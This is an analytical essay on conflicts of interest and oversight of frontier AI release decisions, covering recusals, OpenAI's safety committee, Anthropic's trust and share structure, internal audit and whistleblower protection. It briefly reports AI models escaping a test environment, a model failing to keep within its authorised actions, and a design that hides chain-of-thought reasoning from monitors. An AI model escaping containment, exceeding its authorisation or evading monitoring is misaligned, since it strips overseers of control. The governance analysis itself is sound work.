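Suppose a chief executive asks the board to approve a release and mentions that his sister's team built the product. A director who has known them both for years may feel that asking for a second opinion would be insulting. Asking would be easier if the company's lawyers had sent round a list of ties beforehand and the siblings left the room before the vote. Labs should also collect this information before they choose reviewers, while a person with a close tie can still turn down the role.

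Advising a stranger about a jar of coins is very different from approving an AI model, and people with reputations to protect may be more careful. Public disclosure also lets journalists and rivals check a lab's claims, which the estimators in these experiments couldn't do. The results are a reason to combine disclosure with another safeguard, but not to keep conflicts secret.

### Paul Christiano's recusal

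In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano, one of the two OpenAI researchers in Open Philanthropy's 2017 statement, was joining its board and its Safety and Security Committee. He was also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates advanced AI models. According to a footnote to the announcement, he would recuse himself in his government role from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

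Without the recusal, Christiano could have helped the government judge a model from a company that he also oversaw. A federal criminal law generally prohibits government employees from working on particular matters that affect the finances of an organisation where they are a director, so he probably had little choice about at least part of the recusal. Recusing himself from all evaluations, not just OpenAI's, also makes sense because a harsh report on a rival's model could help OpenAI, and he might learn secrets about that model during testing.

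The government loses a lot of expertise as a result. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021, contributed to the method of training models on human feedback during that time, and later founded the Alignment Research Center. At CAISI and its predecessor, he worked on evaluating frontier models, including abilities that could threaten national security. The recusal stops him from doing this work for the government while he serves on OpenAI's committee. Others at CAISI can run the tests, but few have his experience.

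It is less clear how far the recusal extends. If CAISI writes guidance on how every lab should test for hacking abilities, rather than evaluating a model, that may not count as an OpenAI matter, but OpenAI could gain or lose a great deal from it. Christiano also can't forget what he has learned about other companies' models, and his colleagues at CAISI may find it awkward to criticise a lab whose safety he helps to oversee.

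The footnote covers only his work for the government. At OpenAI, he may have to judge the work of people he used to work with, or compare the company's safeguards with those of Anthropic, where his former housemates Dario Amodei and Karnofsky now work. He has also been a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. These ties could bias him in different directions, and some are many years old. They are much weaker reasons for recusal than a current seat on OpenAI's board, but the committee should know about them.

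The announcement disclosed the recusal in its last line. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* covered the official's appointment and his government work but not the recusal, so many people who heard the news probably never learned that he had given up part of his government role.

### Why a chief executive can hardly step aside

Recusal works best for conflicts that come up occasionally. A chief executive who has invested in a start-up can let someone else decide whether the company gets early access to a model. OpenAI handled its deal with Reddit, a company in which Altman owned shares, in a similar way.

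A chief executive who owns a large part of the lab has a conflict of interest in every major release. If he recused himself each time, he would give up one of the most important parts of his job. He would still influence the outcome, because he sets the budget, hires the senior staff and announces the products long before anyone signs the final approval. Recusal would also make it harder to hold him responsible for a bad release.

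Finding a replacement inside the company is difficult too. OpenAI's framework already allows the chief executive to designate someone else to approve a release, but that person works for him. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer was another co-founder when Karnofsky arrived, so leaving the decision to that officer would not have removed the financial conflict of interest.

A better way to delegate would be to let people without a large stake decide whether the risk is acceptable. The chief executive could then choose when and how to launch a model they had cleared, but could not overrule them on safety. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee that might be suitable, since The Standard reports that its members are two outside directors, Vas Narasimhan and Christopher Liddell. Both own shares, though far fewer than the founders.

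Divestment, meaning selling or giving away shares, addresses the financial conflict directly. Anthropic's co-founders each sold only about 1.4% of their shares in the public offering. The sale may still have made a difference, because someone with hundreds of millions of dollars in cash has less need for the rest. But people who already have more than they can spend may want shares for other reasons, such as status or charity, and selling a few more wouldn't change that.

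Full divestment would also remove a financial reason to avoid a disaster that would ruin the company, although the decision-maker's reputation and career would still depend on the company. Divestment would not change personal ties or outside investments like Altman's.

In a **blind trust**, an independent trustee manages someone's assets without telling the owner what it buys and sells. This can work well for a politician with shares in a hundred companies, who soon loses track of what she owns, but a founder who puts $20 billion of Anthropic shares into a trust knows what is in it. American government ethics rules therefore treat the original assets as a conflict until the trustee has sold them or they have become almost worthless. A blind trust only helps a founder if the trustee has instructions to sell, which makes it a slower form of divestment.

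**A binding pledge** would oblige the founders to give away the shares they have promised to charity. Its effect depends on how much a founder cares about the money she gives away. In the earlier example, an impartial decider would release a model if the chance of serious harm was below 2%, while an executive who felt a private loss of 30 from delay would accept a chance of up to 5%. Suppose that this loss comes entirely from her shares and that she must give away 80% of them. Her private loss falls to 6 and her threshold to 2.6% if she cares only about the money she keeps, but her threshold stays at 5% if she cares just as much about the money going to her favourite charities.

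A different kind of pledge would work better against the first motive. If a founder agreed to keep a fixed sum, such as $100 million, and give away everything above it, changes in the share price would not affect her own wealth unless a fall wiped out nearly her whole stake. The pledge would do nothing about the second motive, because she might still want the charities to receive as much as possible.

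Anthropic will give employees other than its co-founders a special class of shares that carry votes on certain matters but no economic rights. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi explains that employees get these votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. A similar arrangement could allow the co-founders to give away their ordinary shares without losing their say in the company.

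### What a recusal rule for releases would need

No major lab appears to publish a rule on when a personal relationship requires someone to recuse themselves from a release decision. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy assign decisions to particular roles, but they don't cover cases where the person in that role is married to the head of the product team. Labs may have internal rules on this, as large companies usually do for contracts and hiring, but outsiders can't tell whether those rules apply to safety reviews or whether anyone follows them.

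Open Philanthropy has published a procedure for its own staff that a lab could adapt. Grant investigators must disclose relatives, romantic partners, close friends, past employers, mentors and sources of financial support that might overlap with their grantmaking, and update the list at least once a year. The legal team consults the organisation's leaders, and may consult the investigator, before deciding which conflicts are material and require the investigator to take further steps.

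A lab's leaders often have the most serious conflicts, so they shouldn't help decide which conflicts are material. The lab's lawyers may own shares too, so an outside director or law firm could decide instead. The recusal rule would also have to name a replacement for each post in advance, because a chief executive who can choose a substitute the week before a launch hasn't really given up control of the decision.

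Employees are entitled to some privacy, and few would disclose a romance if they expected the lab to publish it in a system card. The lab could keep the details confidential and publish only the job titles of those who took part in the decision, how many people recused themselves and who replaced them.

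## Boards, committees and trusts that can stop a release

A chief executive who can't recuse herself from every launch could still answer to people with nothing to gain from it. OpenAI and Anthropic have each set up a body that is meant to provide such a check, and each calls its body independent. But a committee member who owns no shares may still owe her seat to the chief executive, and a trustee whom nobody can dismiss may hear about a model only after customers have it. Six questions help to show how independent such a body is:

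- Who appoints its members?
- Who can remove or overrule them?
- What do they own, and who pays them?
- What do they get to see before a release?
- Can they veto a release or only advise?
- Have they ever said no?

A member's willingness to refuse a release depends partly on who appoints her, who can remove her and what financial interests she has. She also needs enough information to judge the release and the formal power to stop it. Past refusals are the best evidence that a body is prepared to use its powers. A body that has never refused a release may be weak, or the lab may have fixed every problem the body raised before it came to a vote.

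### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on May 28, 2024. OpenAI (2024) named four directors to lead it: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman. Five senior employees also joined, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and of preparedness, the team that tests for dangerous capabilities. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes.

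This first version was not very independent. Altman would have judged releases he was responsible for as chief executive, and the employees would have judged their own teams' work. Taylor and D'Angelo both ran companies that used or resold OpenAI's models. But the employees knew the models well, which part-time directors rarely do.

In September 2024, OpenAI re-formed the committee without Altman or the employees. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed on. Altman kept his seat on the full board, from which the committee draws its members.

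The committee's position became more secure in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, whose offices supervise charities, negotiated conditions for the change. In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, O'Brien (2025) reports that OpenAI promised to put safety and security decisions before financial considerations. Kolter would sit on the Foundation's board but not the company's, though he could attend all of the company board's meetings and see the information it received about AI safety decisions. He is the only person besides California's attorney general named in that state's agreement with OpenAI.

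The other three members were less separate from the business, because OpenAI gave the company and the Foundation mostly the same directors. A person who sits on both boards may help approve a revenue plan in one meeting and then have to decide in another whether to block the product that the plan depends on. Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026, so it has five members if nobody has left since O'Brien's report.

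The Foundation's directors choose their own successors and the committee's members. Investors therefore can't vote out a committee member who delays a launch, but the other directors could replace that member. They would probably find it awkward to remove Kolter, given his place in the California agreement. That protection may not last, because the agreement could change. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify it if the company's structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price. OpenAI doesn't plan to list its shares before 2027, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*.

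Kolter has a career outside OpenAI, which should make it easier for him to refuse a release. He knew the lab's founders well enough to attend its 2015 launch party, but a Delaware judge would probably give this little weight, as the court did with the wedding reception in *Beam*. D'Angelo has a clearer secondary interest, since his company, Quora, could gain from some OpenAI releases and lose from others.

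The committee's view of a model depends heavily on what OpenAI's own staff tell it. Nathan Calvin, the critic who later challenged Dario Amodei about Anthropic's record, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter's group, particularly if it could hire staff. Without its own staff to examine the raw test results, the committee would have to rely on summaries by people who report to the executives seeking approval.

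Descriptions of the committee's power differ slightly. O'Brien writes that it has the authority to halt a release it finds unsafe. Kolter said the members could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". Such a request amounts to a veto if OpenAI has to comply with it. Even so, a launch can go ahead without the committee's approval unless the committee or the board steps in.

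### What the committee has done with its power

Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. Some secrecy is reasonable, since employees may speak more openly in private and a detailed account of a refusal could reveal a weakness to attackers. But OpenAI could publish the number of delays each year without naming the models, which would at least show whether the committee ever used its power.

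GPT-6 Astra was probably the committee's hardest case, because OpenAI began releasing the model and classified it as Critical in cybersecurity in the same month, September 2026. The committee had the power to stop the release and evidently did not use it. That may have been the right decision, given the stronger safeguards OpenAI had added. But to judge whether the members examined the case thoroughly or simply accepted the company's conclusion, outsiders would need to know whether they held a vote, what evidence they saw and whether they set any conditions.

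Reuters reported in September 2026, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Reuters attributed the decision to OpenAI as a whole, so it is unclear whether the committee, Altman or the staff who ran the tests made it. If the committee insisted on the delay, this is the best evidence so far that OpenAI's outside check works, but if Altman made the decision on his staff's advice, it shows instead that insiders can refuse a release that their company wants.

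### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic instead put its overseers outside the board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five people with no financial stake in the company who can choose and remove a growing share of its directors, and that share is now a majority.

Four of the five seats on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) were filled in October 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. Richard Fontaine, another trustee, runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, joined in June, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October.

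None of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety. thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. This may matter less than it seems, because Bernanke spent years making unpopular decisions on incomplete evidence, which is a large part of judging a release. But he would need someone else to tell him whether a test of a model's hacking ability was any good, and the people best placed to do so work for the company.

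The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, according to loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. On this account, neither Anthropic's chief executive nor its investors vote for trustees. But loops noted that the trust agreement was not public, so there might be further rules on how trustees are chosen.

Turnover among the trustees has been high. In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the Supreme Court of California, but he was not among the four trustees Lichtenberg named nine months later. Two of those four had served less than six months when Anthropic listed its shares. New trustees have had little time to befriend the executives, but also little time to learn how the company works.

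A trustee without a financial stake can still have personal ties. Shah was once managing director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky co-founded, though Karnofsky was by then running Open Philanthropy. Cuéllar was president of the Carnegie Endowment when Karnofsky worked there. These ties are weak, and neither shows a friendship. Christiano had a stronger tie, having shared a house with Dario Amodei before becoming a trustee. Hwang and Kim's findings about company directors suggest that Anthropic should ask its trustees about such ties as well as their investments.

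### What the trustees see and what they can stop

The trustees gained some powers over safety in April 2026, when Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company must now brief them regularly. They can request an outside review of a Risk Report and can approve the company's choice of reviewers. This lets them check the staff's account of a model, but only if they notice a reason to do so.

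Anthropic's trustees can directly block a release, by refusing to approve the Risk Report, only when the case for release relies heavily on marginal risk analysis, which compares the model with rivals' models. They usually learn of other releases after the decision. Anthropic's executives presumably make the first judgment about whether a case relies heavily enough on this comparison to need the trust's approval.

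This veto is also part of a policy that Anthropic often revises. Four new versions took effect between April and July 2026. One of them gave the trustees more power, but a future version could reduce it.

The trust's main power is over the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trustees can't dismiss Dario Amodei themselves and would have to appoint directors willing to do it. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, the final prospectus describes the trustees' role as appointing directors and giving advice, while the board sets strategy. Replacing directors is a serious threat in a long dispute, but it would probably take too long to stop a launch a week away.

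An empty seat on the board weakens even this power. According to loops, Anthropic's board had seven seats before the listing. Ordinary shareholders had elected the two Amodeis, investors had elected Yasmin Razavi, and the trust had the right to fill the other four. But one of the trust's directors, Jay Kreps, had resigned in May, and his seat was still vacant in early October. That left three directors on each side, so a vote could have tied, and the chief executive would have broken the tie.

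The chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest in the vote. Dario Amodei could therefore have settled a tied vote over a major release if only a private deal with the company counted as a conflict, but not if his stake of almost $20 billion did. The trustees could have avoided the question by filling the vacant seat.

The trust is not publicly known to have blocked a release or removed a director. Its power to approve some Risk Reports and request outside reviews is recent, so this may have more to do with how little time the trust has had than with a lack of courage among the trustees.

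### Anthropic's share classes and the founders' votes

Anthropic had five classes of shares when it completed its public offering on November 20 (Anthropic, 2026). Three of them carry no right to the company's profits and exist to distribute votes.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
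| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, from a single share | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

In *Anthropic goes public*, Vonk (2026), a blogger who uses Anthropic's model Claude every day, writes that public investors pay but don't decide. Class N also stops Google, which both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, from using its shares to influence Anthropic's decisions.

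The founders can use the Class F share to elect all of the board except the trust's directors, and to defeat any ordinary shareholder proposal. They also own Class A shares. If they hold about a tenth of those shares and all vote together, they control roughly 55% of the votes on general matters (50.1% plus a tenth of 49.9%). Lichtenberg calculates that a co-founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in the Class F vote.

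A simple majority of the seven founders can make most decisions on how to use the Class F share. The Amodei siblings therefore need at least two of the other five to agree with them. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share generally follows the split among Class A voters. This gives Dario Amodei less power than a founder who controls a company alone, although the people who could outvote him are old friends with almost identical stakes.

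The Amodei siblings' influence could grow as other founders leave. Class F lasts as long as at least three founders remain in the group. If the Amodeis were two of the last three, they would form a majority and could direct 50.1% of the votes on most matters without anyone else's agreement.

If the number stays below three for 90 days in a row, Anthropic takes back the share 450 days later without payment. The founders' special vote could therefore outlast their majority by about a year and a half. The trust would keep its right to appoint directors, and Class A shareholders would elect the other directors. According to The Standard, the board would then split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder.

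### Who can overrule the trust

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have never had final authority. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that, under the original design, a supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. It describes this power as a failsafe that protects stockholders from the trustees. The required majority would grow as Anthropic's technology became more powerful and the company gained experience with the trust.

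*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the public could not judge the trust's strength without knowing how large the supermajority had to be. It added that the company and some large and long-standing stockholders could enforce the trust agreement against the trustees, but that it was unclear what they could make the trustees do.

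The listing appears to have given insiders a larger role. Thezvi reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the trust. The employees' votes come from the Class E shares they receive for pledging stock to charity.

Some kind of override is reasonable because the trustees choose their own successors. Without one, nobody could correct a trust that had become reckless or come under the influence of a competitor or a government. Investors also wanted reassurance after the 2023 crisis at OpenAI. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there, and that he said no.

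The people who can overrule Anthropic's trust work on the models it is supposed to oversee, and most of them own shares. Outside investors have a financial interest too, but they haven't spent years working beside the chief executive. At OpenAI in 2023, most of the staff sided with Altman against the directors who had dismissed him. Anthropic's staff might be more willing to support the trustees in a dispute about safety, since many joined because they worry about AI, but the trustees would still have to persuade people with friendships and money at stake.

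The trustees' power to stop a release depends heavily on the conditions for overriding them. If founders and employees needed 85% of the votes on each side and had to wait six months, the trustees could hold out during a dispute over a single model. If a bare majority could override them overnight, the trustees would have to consider before every refusal whether the staff would accept it.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

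Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum must approve a model before release. This gives it one advantage over OpenAI's committee, since a launch can't go ahead just because nobody objected. But the forum is part of Google's management, and outsiders don't know who its members are or who can remove them. Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet, so they have the final say over who sits on Alphabet's board.

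Google employees often receive Alphabet shares, so the forum's members probably benefit financially from successful launches. Their financial interest may be weaker than at a company that sells only AI, because Alphabet also earns money from search, advertising and other businesses. One delayed model would affect its share price less. The pressure to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic could still be strong.

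Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and board chair, and he controls a majority of its votes. A director who tried to stop a release he wanted would need his votes to keep her seat. Elon Musk is in a similar position at xAI, which is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX. The Straits Times reports that SpaceX's recent public offering concentrated power in his hands, while Anthropic's plan spreads it among seven people.

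A dispute at Meta shows how little outsiders can do when a founder controls the votes. Shareholder activists tried for years to raise children's safety at annual meetings, and the company resisted. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue. The case did not concern the release of an AI model, and the settlement doesn't prove that the activists were right about everything. But they had identified a risk that became very expensive, and they could not make Meta act on it earlier.

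A controlling founder can also make a company safer. Zuckerberg or Musk could delay a model for a year, and investors could not remove him for it. No other arrangement is as effective when the founder is cautious, but when he isn't, nobody inside the company can overrule him, and the public has to rely on outside evaluators and the law.

### Should insiders or outsiders decide?

Insiders know far more about a model than trustees do. An engineer who has watched it for months may realise that a reassuring test result only reflects how her colleagues happened to set up the test, while a trustee who reads the result in a briefing has no reason to doubt it. Insiders can also act quickly. When OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in July 2026, the staff who ran them could shut them down far sooner than trustees could have elected new directors.

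Founders who control the votes can also protect a cautious decision from investors. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic warns investors its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities. If ordinary shareholders controlled the board, they could replace directors who did this. Supporters of founder control sometimes also point to financial results. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, showing that technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years after listing. Those figures don't measure whether the companies' products were safe.

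The record gives the insiders some support, since people with a great deal to lose have sometimes chosen caution. OpenAI paused part of its training in August 2026 at considerable cost, and Anthropic delayed Mythos. Insiders may also deserve credit for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. But each of these decisions followed a warning that was hard to ignore, so they are weak evidence of how insiders would decide closer cases. Knowledge also helps only if it reaches the decision-maker accurately, and Toner and Murati say this did not always happen under Altman.

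Outsiders are supposed to be able to refuse a release without losing friends or a lot of money. Rose and colleagues' experiment supports this, since directors who imagined that they were not friends with the chief executive were less willing to cut research for the sake of a bonus. OpenAI's outside directors were also willing to dismiss a popular chief executive in 2023, but pressure from employees and investors led the board to reverse the decision.

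Since then, neither OpenAI's committee nor Anthropic's trust is publicly known to have stopped a release. The case for relying on outsiders therefore still rests mainly on their incentives and on research about company boards, while the case for insiders includes several delayed releases.

Instead of choosing one group, a lab could let either group stop a release and require both to approve it. This would answer most of the argument about speed, because a lab needs to stop a dangerous model quickly but can usually wait a few days to launch one. If a launch is urgent, for example because the model could help hospitals fix a security flaw before criminals exploit it, the lab could give a small trusted group access first.

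A second judge can help even if it is less expert than the first. Suppose, for illustration, that insiders approve 20% of unsafe models and outsiders approve 40%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both groups will approve only 8% of unsafe models (20% × 40%). But if the outsiders read only the insiders' report and always accept its conclusion, the figure stays at 20%.

Requiring both approvals would also hold back more safe models. If insiders wrongly reject 10% of them and outsiders reject 20%, and their mistakes are again unrelated, the lab will delay 28% of its safe releases. That may be acceptable for a model near a dangerous threshold, where an error could kill many people, but it would be excessive for a minor update. Anthropic already requires the trust's approval in one kind of difficult case. It could extend that requirement to any model that its staff can't confidently place below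 a threshold, and let the trustees decide which models qualify.

The table compares the existing bodies. For Meta and xAI, where no independent body is known to have a veto over releases, it describes the controlling founder instead.

| Question | OpenAI's SSC | Anthropic's LTBT | Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum | Founder of Meta or xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the members? | The Foundation's board | The existing trustees | Unconfirmed | The founder controls the votes that elect the board |
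| Who can remove or overrule them? | The Foundation's board | Trustees decide on new terms; founders and employees can overrule the trust together, according to thezvi | Unconfirmed | No shareholder or director without the founder's consent |
| What do they own, and who pays them? | At least one member has an outside AI business; pay unconfirmed | No financial stake in Anthropic; pay unconfirmed | Probably Alphabet shares and a Google salary | A very large stake in the company |
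| What do they see? | The chair can observe the company board and see its safety information | Regular briefings, and outside reviews on request | Unconfirmed | Anything the founder asks for |
| Can they veto a release? | Yes, by delaying or halting it | Only where the trust must approve the Risk Report | Yes, by withholding approval | Yes |
| Have they ever said no? | The chair declined to say | No publicly known case | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

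## Safety officers and staff inside the lab

OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust both depend on what their labs' employees tell them. By the time a director or trustee reads about a model, those employees have chosen the tests, interpreted the scores and decided which doubts to mention. The main judges of risk at this stage are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG).

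### The Responsible Scaling Officer and the Safety Advisory Group

Under Anthropic's current policy, the same person, the RSO, approves releases with the chief executive, proposes changes to the policy, decides how to interpret it, and handles reports that someone has broken it. The RSO also checks major contracts against the policy and makes sure that safety work has enough resources.

OpenAI divides safety work among leaders from different parts of the company. Its Safety Advisory Group oversees the Preparedness Framework and recommends safeguards. Executives make the final decision, though AiNews reports that they are supposed to act on the group's advice.

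| Question | Anthropic's RSO | OpenAI's SAG |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them? | Unconfirmed | OpenAI's leadership |
| Whom do they report to? | Unconfirmed | They advise the CEO or the CEO's designee |
| Do they decide or recommend? | Decide, jointly with the CEO | Recommend |
| Who holds the post? | Jared Kaplan from October 2024; current holder unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Are they founders or shareholders? | Kaplan is a co-founder with shares worth about $19.8 billion at the offer price | Unconfirmed |

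Kaplan is also the chief science officer, so if he is still the RSO, he presumably has to judge models that his own researchers helped build.

The SAG's view of a model depends on the staff who test it, and OpenAI reorganised some of them in the summer of 2026. The *Financial Times* reported that the company had dissolved its Preparedness team, which tested for catastrophic risks, and moved senior members elsewhere. OpenAI denied this, and a spokesperson quoted in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) said that the research leaders for hacking, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The head of safety can influence much of what the SAG reads, so that person's ties to product executives matter as much as those of SAG members.

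### What a co-founder can check

A safety officer who shares the founders' wealth and friendships can still check many facts, such as whether staff ran a promised test, whether a new monitoring system is working, and whether a contract lets a customer avoid a safeguard. The answers are in the records, where someone else could look them up later.

A safety officer is less reliable when the answer depends on her interpretation. For example, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls about what the company's policy means, and so could help decide whether a comparison with rival models played "a major role" in a decision. If it did, the board and the trust have a veto. An officer who dreads an argument with an old friend might honestly conclude that the comparison played only a minor role, and outsiders would probably never learn that the officer had a choice.

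Anthropic's external reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company, and they may not be related to, romantically involved with or living with anyone who works there. Anthropic's policy has no such rule for its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). Most employees own shares, so an employee could hardly meet all of these conditions, but Anthropic could choose an RSO who is not a founder and pay that person a fixed salary.

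The policy also has no procedure for a disagreement between the RSO and the chief executive. A stubborn RSO is a strong safeguard if either of them can block a release, but the RSO's approval adds little in a disagreement if the chief executive's view prevails.

### An audit team that reports to the board

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes a check that most listed companies already use in some form. This check divides responsibility for risk among three "lines". The first line is the people who make and sell the product. The second is specialists who advise and challenge them. The third is internal audit, a permanent team of employees who examine the other two lines and report directly to the board rather than to management.

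OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) belongs mainly to the second line of defense. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) spans the first and second lines, because the officer approves releases and also oversees compliance with the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Neither can do the third line's job of telling the board how far to trust management's account of the risk.

An internal auditor examining a release could start by asking why the lab had tested for some dangers and not others. She could compare its list with those of other labs through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. She could then try to predict later results from the early ones, which would show how much the tests reveal about the model outside the lab.

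The people who test a model during training are often the people building it, and they may play down a worrying score without realising it. Schuett therefore suggests that auditors attend the meetings where staff discuss results and challenge readings that seem too favourable. Auditors could also hire outside hackers to attack the lab's security, and use interviews and documents to check whether staff follow the intent of the safety framework or only meet its formal requirements. At the meetings about test results, they could compare the names of those present with a confidential list of staff relationships and shareholdings.

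Helen Toner did a small part of an internal auditor's job when she checked Altman's account of the GPT-4 approvals against the paperwork. An auditor would ask for the paperwork every time, so the board would not have to rely on a director deciding to check. Schuett does not claim that internal audit would have prevented the 2023 crisis at OpenAI.

Audits would slow some releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors might have found flaws that took weeks or months more to fix. He argues that such delays can also benefit the company, citing the $100 billion in market value that Alphabet lost after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. Bard's factual errors, though, were much easier to notice than a rare catastrophic risk would be.

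Auditors can also lose their independence. They work in the same building as the executives, and Schuett warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence them. An auditor who stays for ten years will probably also make friends at the lab. Few people understand both auditing and frontier AI, so a lab may fill the role with auditors who miss technical mistakes or with AI researchers who have never had to challenge a boss. Studies in other industries link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but this may be because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors.

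None of the leading labs seemed to have an internal audit team when Schuett wrote, and it is unconfirmed whether any has since created one to examine safety decisions. Anthropic may have internal auditors for its accounts now that it is a listed company, but they would need different skills to assess a test of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. The company has committed to regular internal reviews of how it carries out its safety policy, and to a review by an outside firm about once a year. The outside review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the firm would check that the right people had approved a Risk Report, but not whether they should have approved it.

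### How employees can report a concern

Anthropic gives employees much of the evidence they would need to object. At least 200 employees receive the full Risk Report, and all staff with regular clearance get a version with minimal redactions. Until July 2026, everyone with that clearance was entitled to the full report, but the company decided some of the information was too sensitive.

An employee who thinks Anthropic has broken its policy can report it anonymously to the RSO or to at least one executive who does not work under the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO, one of the people who can receive it must be a director. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, protect the employee from retaliation and update the board on all such reports every quarter. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements (contracts that forbid people to criticise a company) to stop current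 or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

The policy does not require the director who receives a complaint about the RSO to be an outsider. That director could be one of the Amodeis, who have known Kaplan for years. The policy also provides no special route for a complaint about the chief executive. The channel is for breaches of the policy, so it may not help an evaluator who believes her colleagues followed every step and still reached the wrong answer.

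Since January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has protected employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A lab may not punish them for reporting a violation of the act, or for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate that the lab's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel for these reports. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to explain how it complies with the act.

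If a covered employee sues, she has to show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The lab must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate reasons. This standard is demanding, and the burden falls on the party that has the records, much as the Oracle court placed it on the company's committee.

The protection has gaps. It may not cover a product engineer who happens to discover a danger, and it does not cover reports to journalists or outside evaluators. A general worry that models are becoming harder to monitor may not qualify as a specific and substantial danger.

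The act may not last in its present form. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* criticises a draft federal bill, promoted by Anthropic, that would stop states from requiring labs to publish safety plans or report incidents. Anthropic has said it will rewrite that part. If Congress removed those duties but kept the whistleblower rules, employees would have fewer violations to report.

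### The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni on October 1, 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR when it investigated the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases and coined the term "pacing" for a deliberate slowdown in AI development. All three had argued for preserving the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers, because researchers can read it for signs of misbehaviour.

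*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* investigation published in the Hindustan Times, traces the researchers' dismissals to a suspected leak. On September 1, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused", and the company began looking for the report's source.

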